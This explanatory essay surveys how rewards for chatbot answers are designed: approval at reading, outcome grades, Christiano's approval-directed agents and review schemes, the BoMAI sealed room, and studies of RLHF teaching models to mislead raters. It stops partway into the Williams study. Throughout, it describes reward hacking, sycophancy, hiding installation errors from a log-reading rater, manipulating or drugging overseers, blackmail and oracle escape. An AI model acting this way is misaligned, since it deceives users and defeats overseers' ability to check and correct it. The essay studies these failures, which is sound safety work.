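# Rewarding an AI's answers: approval when they are read or outcomes measured later

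## Answers as actions, and the two moments at which they can be rewarded

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the action, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. AI developers use these methods to shape how chatbots such as ChatGPT reply to people, where each action is an answer. What the chatbot learns to say depends on how its developers compute the reward. They can have someone judge the answer on reading it, or they can wait until somebody has acted on the answer and compute the reward from what happens.

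An AI's answers can be treated as actions even when it only produces text, because people read the answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied the purest case, an "oracle" confined so tightly that it can do nothing except answer questions. They modelled the oracle as an agent that picks one output from a list to maximise its reward. They also assumed it was so capable that at least one output on the list would lead to its release, on the grounds that a design that is safe in the hardest case is safe in easier ones too. An oracle can influence people without that ability. News aggregators, which they offer as a weak present-day oracle, already do so by serving stories that reinforce what readers believe.

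### How training acts on answers

A system's policy is its rule for acting in a given situation. For a language model, the actions are answers, and the policy gives each possible answer to a question a probability. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how it changes these probabilities. It gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This works even if the model has no information about why an answer was rated highly.

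An episode is the stretch of interaction over which rewards add up. In a board game it may run to a hundred moves, and training then aims at the highest expected value of a sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps, counted from a given action, whose rewards are included when training adjusts that action. With a long horizon, training can reinforce a sacrifice on move 10 because it wins the game on move 60. With a horizon of one step, only the action's own reward counts, and researchers call this myopic optimisation.

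In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an RLHF episode usually consists of one prompt and one reply, with a single reward for the whole reply. The reply does not determine the next prompt, so the horizon is one step. Implementations usually set γ to 1, which helps the algorithm treat all the word fragments of a reply as parts of one action but does not extend the horizon beyond that reply. Developers can also treat a long conversation as an episode of many steps, and then they have to choose the horizon.

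### From the answer to its effects

For a piece of advice, the events run in this order:

1. The system writes an answer.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader acts on it, or decides not to.
4. The world changes as a result.
5. Someone, or some instrument, measures the result.

Reading-time approval enters at step 2. A rater judges the answer before it has had any effects, and that judgement sets the reward. The rater may be the reader, as when a ChatGPT user presses the thumbs-up button, but is often a paid assessor or another model, neither of which will act on the advice. A nutritionist who scores a diet plan will consider how the dieter is likely to fare, but she makes that forecast at step 2, so the reward depends on the effects she expects and not on the actual effects. Some researchers have proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly.

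An outcome grade enters at step 5, and Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that AI training should move towards such grades. They call ratings given at reading "human prejudgement" and rewards from measured effects "grounded". An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. Both judgements come from people, but the second is made after the recipe has been tried. In their example of a health assistant, the reward would come from resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. They argue that a system trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies better than the ones its raters already appreciate. That is a serious limitation, but raters can also approve strategies that are worse than they look, and a grounded reward corrects this only where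 the measurement detects what is wrong.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the timeline into an interaction phase, which lasts until some time k, and an acting phase, which runs from k to k + N, long enough for the user to experience the results. It defines the user's utility as a discounted sum, over the acting phase alone, of how well each state and action suits the user's preferences. Under that definition, a rating at the end of the conversation reflects only the user's prediction of utility, and that prediction rests on beliefs the answer has just helped to form. The definition fits advice better than it fits jokes or poems, which deliver most of their value when the user reads them (step 2), so a rating given then comes close to measuring that value.

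Developers do move along this timeline. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that a focus on short-term feedback had led to an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, and that it would instead weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

### Marking against an answer key

A large part of current training uses neither signal. When a mathematics problem has a known solution, or a program must pass a fixed set of tests, a computer can mark the answer at once. Lambert's textbook calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The open training recipe Tülu 3 applied it to about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 was trained with it on a large scale, then went through a stage that combined it with rewards for human preference. The mark would be the same if nobody ever read the answer or acted on it.

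The terms are easy to confuse, because research on reasoning models uses "outcome reward" for this kind of mark. In *VeriGate* (2026), for instance, an outcome reward is a single score for a whole response, typically based only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. These two rewards differ in how much of the text one score covers. An outcome grade instead depends on what someone observes in the world after the system has answered.

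Forecasts are a borderline case, because a forecast's grade can depend partly on the forecast's own effects. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends verifiable rewards to questions that can only be settled later, and treats the events as resolving independently of the model. As long as they do, the only difference from an ordinary answer key is that this one arrives late. But Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, gave two cases in which the forecast affects the event. Traders who read a forecast of next week's share price will trade on it, which may make it wrong. A respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy.

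### What lies between the answer and the reward

Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors analysed such cases with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and certain nodes stand for the agent's decision and its reward. In their diagram of a question-answering system, the question and the answer both point to the reward, since correctness depends on what the user asked and what the system replied. The answer also points to the state of the world, because people read it, and the state of the world points to the reward. For advice, a stripped-down version of the two signals looks like this:

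```
Reading-time approval
  answer → rater's impression → reward
  answer → reader's decision → state of the world

Outcome grade
  answer → reader's decision → state of the world → measurement → reward
```

An answer's consequences don't affect its reward if the reward is approval given when the answer is read. If the reward is instead a grade of later outcomes, the answer can affect it only through those consequences.

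The position of a variable matters because of what an agent could gain by influencing it. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could raise its reward by controlling that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave a stricter version, the instrumental control incentive, which also requires that the agent's decision can reach the variable. Take the reward that an optimal policy can expect. Now suppose that one variable, X, takes the value that some other decision d would have given it, while the decision's effects through every other route stay as they were. If the expected reward changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X:

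E[reward, with X as d would have set it] ≠ E[reward]

They proved that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The opinions a user held beforehand affect the clicks, but the system cannot change them, so it has no such incentive for those opinions. The diagram does permit the incentive for the user's later opinions, because the posts affect them and they affect the clicks. A system might then gain clicks by stirring up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

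By the same test, reading-time approval gives the agent a control incentive over the rater's impression but not over what later happens to the reader. An outcome grade gives it a control incentive over the reader's decision, the state of the world and the measurement. Outcome grades are attractive because the agent can earn reward by leaving people better off, but it can also earn reward by getting them to hope for less or by interfering with the measurement.

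Here, "incentive" describes the set-up, not desires. A designer can use it to identify which policies would earn the most reward, but a model in training may never find them. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what causes what. It is easy to miss an arrow, for example when the person rating next month's answers has lived with the results of this month's. The state of the world then affects a later reward, and whether that reward shapes this month's answer depends on the optimisation horizon. The consequences of an answer can therefore affect reward even when every answer is rated as it is read.

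### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides it into single-step and multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action receives a high reward. The standard example is flattery, where an answer tells the user what they like to hear and the user rates it well. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward over several actions, at least two of which are each necessary for that total but not enough alone.

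A step ends when the system receives a reward or some response it could react to, so a single misleading answer that is rewarded a year later is still a single-step hack. In a multi-step hack, a shop's chatbot might use Monday's answer to persuade a customer that independent reviews are worthless, and get a poor rating for it. On Friday it exaggerates a product's merits, and the customer, who has stopped checking reviews, rates the answer highly. Training can reinforce the pair if the horizon covers both answers, but with a one-step horizon only the poor rating counts for Monday's answer, and such answers become rarer.

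Armstrong and O'Rourke had a similar worry about one of their oracle designs, and insisted that its reward depend only on the next output. Otherwise, a series of individually safe outputs might together allow the oracle to escape. Farquhar's group consider multi-step hacks much harder to detect than single-step ones, partly because early steps can interfere with the evaluation of later ones. Their method, MONA, combines myopic optimisation with ratings that include the rater's forecast of how useful an action will be. They acknowledge that a short horizon doesn't prevent flattery or any other hack that fits inside one answer.

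### An invented example: the television without 8K

Diagrams like this don't show magnitudes, so here is a small example with made-up numbers. Its subject comes from a simulated shop in which Liang and colleagues trained chatbots. A shopper asks an online assistant which of three televisions, A, B or C, has 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format. None of them does. Ratings run from 1 to 5. Benefit is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if she buys a television that doesn't meet her needs at all.

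| Answer | Rating at reading | Rating a month later | Real benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: none of them has 8K | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| False: A has 8K | 4.5 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Persuasive: 8K is not worth having, so buy B | 3.8 | 4.4 | −0.3 |

The rating at reading picks the false answer, the rating a month later picks the persuasive one, and real benefit picks the honest one.

A common training rule compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, then makes the answer more or less likely according to the difference. If the assistant tries each of the three answers once, the average rating at reading is 3.9. The false answer is 0.6 above that average, the persuasive answer 0.1 below and the honest answer 0.5 below, so training favours the false answer from the start. A month later, the average is about 3.4, and the false answer is about 1.6 below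 it because the shopper has unpacked the television and looked at the picture. The honest answer is about 0.5 above the average and the persuasive answer about 1.0 above, so training on these later ratings makes both more likely at first. As the false answer becomes rarer, however, the average rises past the honest answer's rating of 3.9, and the honest answer starts to become less likely too.

The later rating is a hindsight rating, an outcome grade that a rater gives after seeing the results. It penalizes the lie, because the shopper still wanted 8K and the television didn't satisfy that wish, but it doesn't penalize the persuasive answer, which changed what the shopper wanted. Other outcome grades would do worse. If the shop rewarded sales, which Silver and Sutton list among the available signals, the false and persuasive answers would tie for the highest score and the honest answer would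 score lowest.

The −0.3 is the figure most open to dispute. On the utility scale that Liang and colleagues used, it would be −1, since the shopper asked for 8K and bought a set without it. The score here is milder because B is a decent television. Both scores are based on what she wanted when she arrived. By what she wanted when she left, she did well, and her 4.4 is accurate. A shop that starts measuring only after the conversation has no record that what she wanted had changed.

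## Choosing the answer a rater would score highest

The shopper rated those answers alone, in a moment, and without the televisions' specifications. An assistant could instead choose its answers by predicting what a better-placed rater would think of them. Paul Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, described an agent that does this. For each action open to it, the agent estimates the rating that a particular person, the overseer, would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

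chosen action = the action a that maximises E[overseer's rating of a]

The agent usually chooses by predicting a rating, without anyone actually giving one. In the simplest version, it contains a system that can assign probabilities to English sentences. For each action, this system predicts the score from 0 to 1 that the overseer would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In that time, he would look up the three televisions, find that none has 8K, and mark down the claim that A does. The shopper's pleasure at hearing the claim would not affect the score, and her disappointment a month later would affect it only as far as the overseer foresaw it.

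Because the rating is hypothetical, the overseer can spend as long on it as he needs. The programmer can also imagine him with powerful computers and many assistants. He can rate very small decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program explores next, and a system built from billions of carefully judged small decisions could be much smarter than he is. Christiano lists hindsight among the overseer's possible resources. Predicting what someone would say with hindsight is close to predicting a grade based on the outcome, so the proposal depends less on approval at the time of reading than its name suggests.

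He also acknowledges that the agent acts only on what looks good to both itself and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits its decisions. In chess, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

### Learning the ratings from examples

Christiano was less comfortable with a harder case, in which the agent has to learn what "approval" means from examples. He later came to see it as the closest match to the way developers train neural networks. The agent goes through a loop:

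1. At time T, it takes the action a with the highest expected value of approval_T(a).
2. It records what it observes next.
3. The overseer may enter a score for any action at any time, including past ones.
4. The agent updates its predictions.

A capable agent will work out that "approval" is whatever number the overseer eventually types in. The same discovery would be dangerous in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that weighs every computable hypothesis about the world and maximises its total future reward. AIXI would try to get control of the typing. Christiano says that his agent "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", and the reason lies in what each agent maximises:

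AIXI: E[r_T + r_T+1 + r_T+2 + …]

Approval-directed agent: E[approval_T(a)]

Suppose an agent could drug its overseer so that he praised everything it did afterward. AIXI would accept a bad score now in exchange for perfect scores from then on. The approval-directed agent considers only the score the overseer would give the drugging itself. If he would give it a 0, almost any ordinary action would score higher.

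But the overseer may enter his score after the action, when he is already drugged. Christiano mentions in a parenthesis that the agent's predictions depend on its predictions about itself, since what the overseer does later depends on what the agent does now. If the agent predicts that it will behave normally, it expects a sober overseer who would condemn the drugging, so it behaves normally. If it predicts that it will drug him, it expects a drugged overseer who ranks the drugging above everything else, so it drugs him. The claim survives in a narrow sense, because the agent never chooses the drugging in order to change the score, but both predictions are self-fulfilling and nothing in the procedure rules out the second.

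Christiano includes a similar loop among his caveats. An agent that expects an outsider to enter fraudulent scores might change its behaviour, and the outsider might get the chance to enter them only because of that change. He thought the approach was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

### Reviewing one action in a hundred

A later essay of his, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, closes much of this gap by separating the actions people score from the actions the system carries out. One learning system, A, proposes actions, and another, B, can challenge them.

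1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system carries it out and nobody scores it.
2. Otherwise, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it doesn't, the system carries out the action and B gets 0.
3. If B challenges, a human operator examines the proposal. She gives A +1 or −1 for the proposal and B +1 or −1 for the challenge. The system then drops the proposal and A makes a new one.

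If B challenged a tenth of the proposals it saw, the operator would judge about ten in every 10,000. A trains only on the cases she scores, so it learns to propose whatever would do best under review, and it proposes the same sort of thing when no review follows. Drugging the operator can't raise the score, because the system never carries out an action she scores. She sees only a description of the action, which can still mislead her, and Christiano treats that as an open problem.

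He calls the general arrangement a *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system consults a person with very small probability and otherwise does what it predicts that person would have told it to do. This depends on unpredictable reviews. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the random choice of whether to review comes after the system has decided, and the system cannot predict it, then reviewed and unreviewed cases cannot differ noticeably, so the system cannot behave well only when it is checked.

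This guarantee covers average performance and does little against rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic and one in 100 goes to review, a catastrophic proposal reaches review about once in ten million decisions. By then the system has carried out about 99 other catastrophic ones. Christiano concedes that for some problems even a few failures are too many.

The operator can call on further approval-directed agents to look for faults in a proposal, and every action those agents take is open to challenge. The scheme works only if the agents can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them, and if a person with such helpers can judge the explanations as though she were as clever as the helpers. A must also be unable to find bad proposals that withstand criticism. In an earlier version, a slightly less capable program screened everything that A and B showed the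 operator. Christiano removed it after realising that A and B might in effect communicate with the screening program, and remarked that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come". He thought B could rebut a lie, but not a threat to the operator or an attack on her computer that registered approval without consulting B. He found it unclear how well the scheme would work with agents much more intelligent than their users.

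### Why the ratings need degrees

Ratings can lead an agent to choose badly even when the rater knows everything and makes no mistakes. Christiano's example is a bridge that may collapse. The agent puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that the rater knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the rater gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. The table compares this with a graded scale, whose numbers are invented.

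| Ratings | Action | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Detour | 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 |

With the all-or-nothing ratings, the agent drives across, because it picks the action most likely to be best, however bad the result if it is wrong. With the graded ratings, it takes the detour, because the overseer rated an unnecessary detour close to a safe crossing and a collapse far below both.

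The overseer has to grade in fine steps, because with these odds the agent takes the detour only if an unnecessary detour scores above about 0.99, or 4.96 on a scale of one to five stars. Christiano's other remedy is to judge the decision by what the agent knew, and give it full marks for crossing only if it knew that the bridge was safe. To do this, the overseer has to understand what the agent was thinking and which possibilities it had considered. Christiano recommends using both remedies.

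Advice raises the same problem. A mushroom expert who can tell from a photograph that a mushroom is edible will prefer the answer "you can eat it" to "have someone check it first". A model that is only 99% sure the mushroom is edible will learn to tell people to eat it. The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF record which answer was better but not by how much, so they carry this risk whenever the rater knows more than the model.

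### The case for approval

Christiano's main argument for using approval despite its drawbacks is that mistakes do less damage. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will behave half-heartedly, and he will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the error. Approval also makes few design choices permanent. A goal-directed agent may keep a wrong goal or a bad way of reasoning about probability, whereas an approval-directed agent can change its own design, and even its overseer, whenever the current overseer would approve. This flexibility is also a danger, because if someone talks the overseer into appointing a bad successor, he has no obvious way to undo it.

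Christiano later placed approval-directed agents in a wider family of "act-based" agents. The family also includes imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All of them serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. A chess player may want to castle, win the game, earn respect for her research team and live a fulfilling life. An act-based agent attends to her wish to castle. It has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thinks users can keep up if they have AI help and can take days to evaluate a decision the system made in seconds.

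Christiano expects such agents to be robust because even a crude model of people predicts that they don't want to be killed or manipulated. A model could still wrongly predict that people approve of whatever maximises a slightly incorrect measure of utility. Christiano considers that a comically bad prediction, which a competent system should at least be unsure about. But the agent takes the action with the highest estimated approval, and that estimate is more likely to be too high than the estimate for a typical action.

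Suppose an agent considers 1,000 answers. A hurried overseer would rate the best honest one 0.90 and a single misleading one 0.95. An agent that maximises the rating would always give the misleading answer, while one that picked at random among the well-rated answers rarely would. So an apathetic overseer makes the agent half-hearted only if the agent doesn't search very hard. Experiments have since found that models learn to mislead their raters.

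### Approval for the steps inside

Christiano saw this problem in 2014. An overseer might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximises his ratings might find those actions. A related worry was that the agent, when predicting ratings, might run a calculation because the result will improve its predictions. It would then be pursuing a goal internally, regardless of its outward behaviour.

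Christiano's answer to both is to apply approval to the agent's internal steps as well. The agent runs a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it. Searching for the overseer's blind spots is also a step, and the overseer would reject it if he recognised it. Christiano gave the example of a function he had written that chose between two optimisation methods by a simple rule. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method to use, then trained a model to predict his label and to ask him when it was unsure. Approval can't guide every step, because a program can't consult anyone before moving a number from one register to another. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs have the same limit, since they too follow their lowest-level instructions without considering any goal.

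This may only move the errors from answers to steps of reasoning, which the overseer can also misjudge. It still helps if bad steps are easier to recognise than the answers they produce. For example, a search for flaws in the rating software is easier to condemn than the innocent-looking answer it finds. Training such a system is a harder problem. The standard methods adjust a network's internal weights according to how its outputs score, and *Concrete approval-directed agents* leaves open whether developers can change these methods so that feedback shapes the internal process. In 2014 Christiano thought that a search that judged agents only by their behaviour probably couldn't produce approval-directed ones. He later changed his mind and made this kind of training his priority.

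Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, took up the idea again. Christiano's methods for building such agents never persuaded him, but he thought people sometimes behave like them. Someone who takes pride in being honest won't trick a person she admires into thinking her honest, because she can already imagine that person's disgust at the plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes points out that people even care how they would look to a cartoon character, which nobody can gain anything by brainwashing.

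By the end of those notes, Byrnes doubts that approval can teach an AI this kind of honesty. Every time an overseer approves of the AI, the overseer will be expressing approval, but only some of those occasions will involve honesty. So the AI is likely to learn to come across well to the overseer, which is a different aim from being what the overseer would approve of. Byrnes also expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because how an answer comes across affects the overseer's immediate reaction. A developer might hope that the honest habit forms first and then stop the learning there, but Byrnes doubts it would.

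He thinks waiting for later approval doesn't help either. An AI that ruthlessly pursues people's pleasure at reading its answers will try to convince them, and people can be convinced by wrong answers. An AI that pursues their long-term pleasure has a reason to take control of the world and brainwash them. He now prefers to start with a built-in dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding things out and telling others. His argument is speculative and concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, but it reveals a weakness in Christiano's reviewed version, where the data consist entirely of scores from an operator. Those scores can't distinguish a model that predicts her considered judgement from one that predicts what will get her to give a good score.

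### An operator in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that maximises reward in the ordinary way but is physically confined to limit what it could gain by doing so. This boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and the remaining steps earn 0.

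The operator therefore gives every reward before she can act on an answer in the outside world. What happens outside may change how she rewards later episodes, but the agent ignores those rewards. In a causal diagram, no chain of arrows runs from an episode's answers through the outside world to that episode's rewards. The room does not prevent multi-step reward hacking within an episode, such as spending ten steps winning the operator's trust and then exploiting it.

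The agent assigns a probability to each of a vast number of models of the world and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead. The probability of this rises with the amount the agent expects to learn from it, and it shrinks towards zero over time. One theorem says that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would:

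lim inf (agent's expected reward − mentor's expected reward) ≥ 0, with probability 1

It assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both the true model of the world and the mentor's true way of choosing. To meet that assumption, the agent has to consider something like every computable world, so such an agent is impossible to build.

The safety theorem has to account for the agent's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of the world. It might model the reward as the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen. Under the wrong model, the agent could expect more reward from tricking the operator into doing something after she leaves that changes the stored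 number.

Their remedy is to make such models improbable from the start. Each model is a program that has ℓ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes, and its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A program can output rewards only during an episode. If it makes an episode's rewards depend on what that episode's answers cause outside, it has to simulate the outside world within the ℓ cells. An accurate program can leave the outside world frozen until the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards match some real quantity that does not depend on the outside effects of the same episode's actions. They proved:

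P(from some episode onwards, the agent's model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0

A severe enough penalty on memory makes it arbitrarily likely that the agent will eventually stop seeing any benefit in influencing the outside world. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true model.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence on the memory assumption in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the above-median entries on a public leaderboard. Larger environments tended to need larger networks. A task described by 3 variables needed a network 8 units wide, while two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. But this compares different tasks,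 and the assumption concerns adding an outside world to the same room, which they name as the next thing to test.

Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. The paper argues informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door stops the rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it.

The room doesn't make the answers correct either. The agent has an incentive to convince the operator, so the truth matters only as far as she can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer, learn from it, and then ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. But the danger depends on what the operator does outside. An agent with no interest in the outside world can still convince her that a harmful medical treatment is good, and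 she can take that treatment out of the room with her. Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail, in which the agent demands reward and threatens damage outside. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once she leaves.

The 2021 paper describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other uses no reward. Instead, after talking to the agent, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters her probability, p, that it will happen. The agent tries to maximise its expected score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it does best by leaving her with accurate beliefs. To discourage it from arranging the events, Cohen and colleagues have it predict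 the record of what happened as though its own actions didn't affect that record. They still use the sealed room, because without it the agent could do better by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

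## How answers win approval without being good

A wrong answer can convince raters in ordinary training, just as it can convince the operator in the sealed room. Advice that only makes its consequences look better to raters gets the same reward as advice that improves them. The most familiar result is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter people, agree with them and endorse whatever they have done.

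### When the rater sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a system when the rater sees only part of what it did. The system passes through a sequence of states, s, which has a true value G(s). The rater sees observations, o, such as a log file or a chat window. From these she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that could lie behind them. She then judges by the average value under that belief:

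apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all s

When she compares two logs, o and o′, the chance that she prefers the first depends on the gap between their apparent values:

P(prefers o to o′) = σ(β × [apparent value of o − apparent value of o′])

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably she picks the log that looks better to her. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so given unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent value and trains the system to maximise that.

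Two errors are possible for any sequence of states. The rater overestimates it if the apparent value is above the true value, and underestimates it if the apparent value is below. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to a system that is best by true value:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the trained system by more on average, and it looks better to her.
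- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the trained system by less on average, but its true value is lower.

They proved that if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics software on a user's computer. It can add a command that discards error messages, and the rater sees only the log. The numbers here are invented. A working installation is worth 6 and a skipped one 0. A failure is worth −2 if the log shows the error, but −5 if the assistant hid it, because the user then has to find the fault without help. The installation works half the time. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation,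 so the rater values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

This assistant learns in training to hide its errors. If the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 40%, she would consider an empty log worse than an error message, and the assistant would learn to show its errors.

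Suspicion can also make the assistant less useful. Suppose that another program installs silently when it succeeds, so an empty log can mean either success or that the assistant never tried. A quiet success is worth 6, and a success with a long, detailed log is worth 5 because the user has to scroll through it. A suspicious rater who thinks an empty log has a 50% chance of meaning success values it at 3, so the assistant learns to print the long log, which is overjustification. A trusting rater gives an empty log a high score, and the surest way to produce one is to install nothing. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of both examples, the assistant's behaviour switched almost exactly where their calculations predicted.

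Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see and what she would infer from it. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four of their test cases. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. The rater sees the same successful installation whether or not the assistant was ready to discard errors, so developers could not learn from any number of ratings how much she would have minded their being discarded. The correction also depends on the rater's beliefs, which developers can only estimate. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes in the estimate do little harm, but only for cases in which the ratings contain enough information.

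### Evaluators with three minutes

The first substantial test on people came the same year. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about seven billion parameters, small by today's standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the questions. One came from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other from a model trained on votes at Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests. The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students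 to judge work the models had produced before and after training. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
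| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find.

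A year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems in the code for this experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to a few hundred. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code never gave the reward model the passage. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so making its arguments sound better was almost the only way to increase its reward.

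Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than chance. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had declined as the reward rose. It did not decline here, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of that decline. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people.

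The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the reanalysis that they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real raters with little time cannot check long documents, and that cutting off long inputs is common outside the largest companies. The reanalysis weakens their claim to have studied a standard form of RLHF, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators, who had the full passage, still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers after training. It also fits Lang and colleagues' account, because a reward model that isn't given the story can reward only how plausible an argument sounds. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem because about a third of its task descriptions were cut short, and nobody has rerun it with full descriptions.

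### Learning which users to mislead

Wen's evaluators were paid to find the truth, but a user who presses the thumbs-up button may simply be pleased. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its messages. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to write more like its well-rated messages and less like its badly rated ones.

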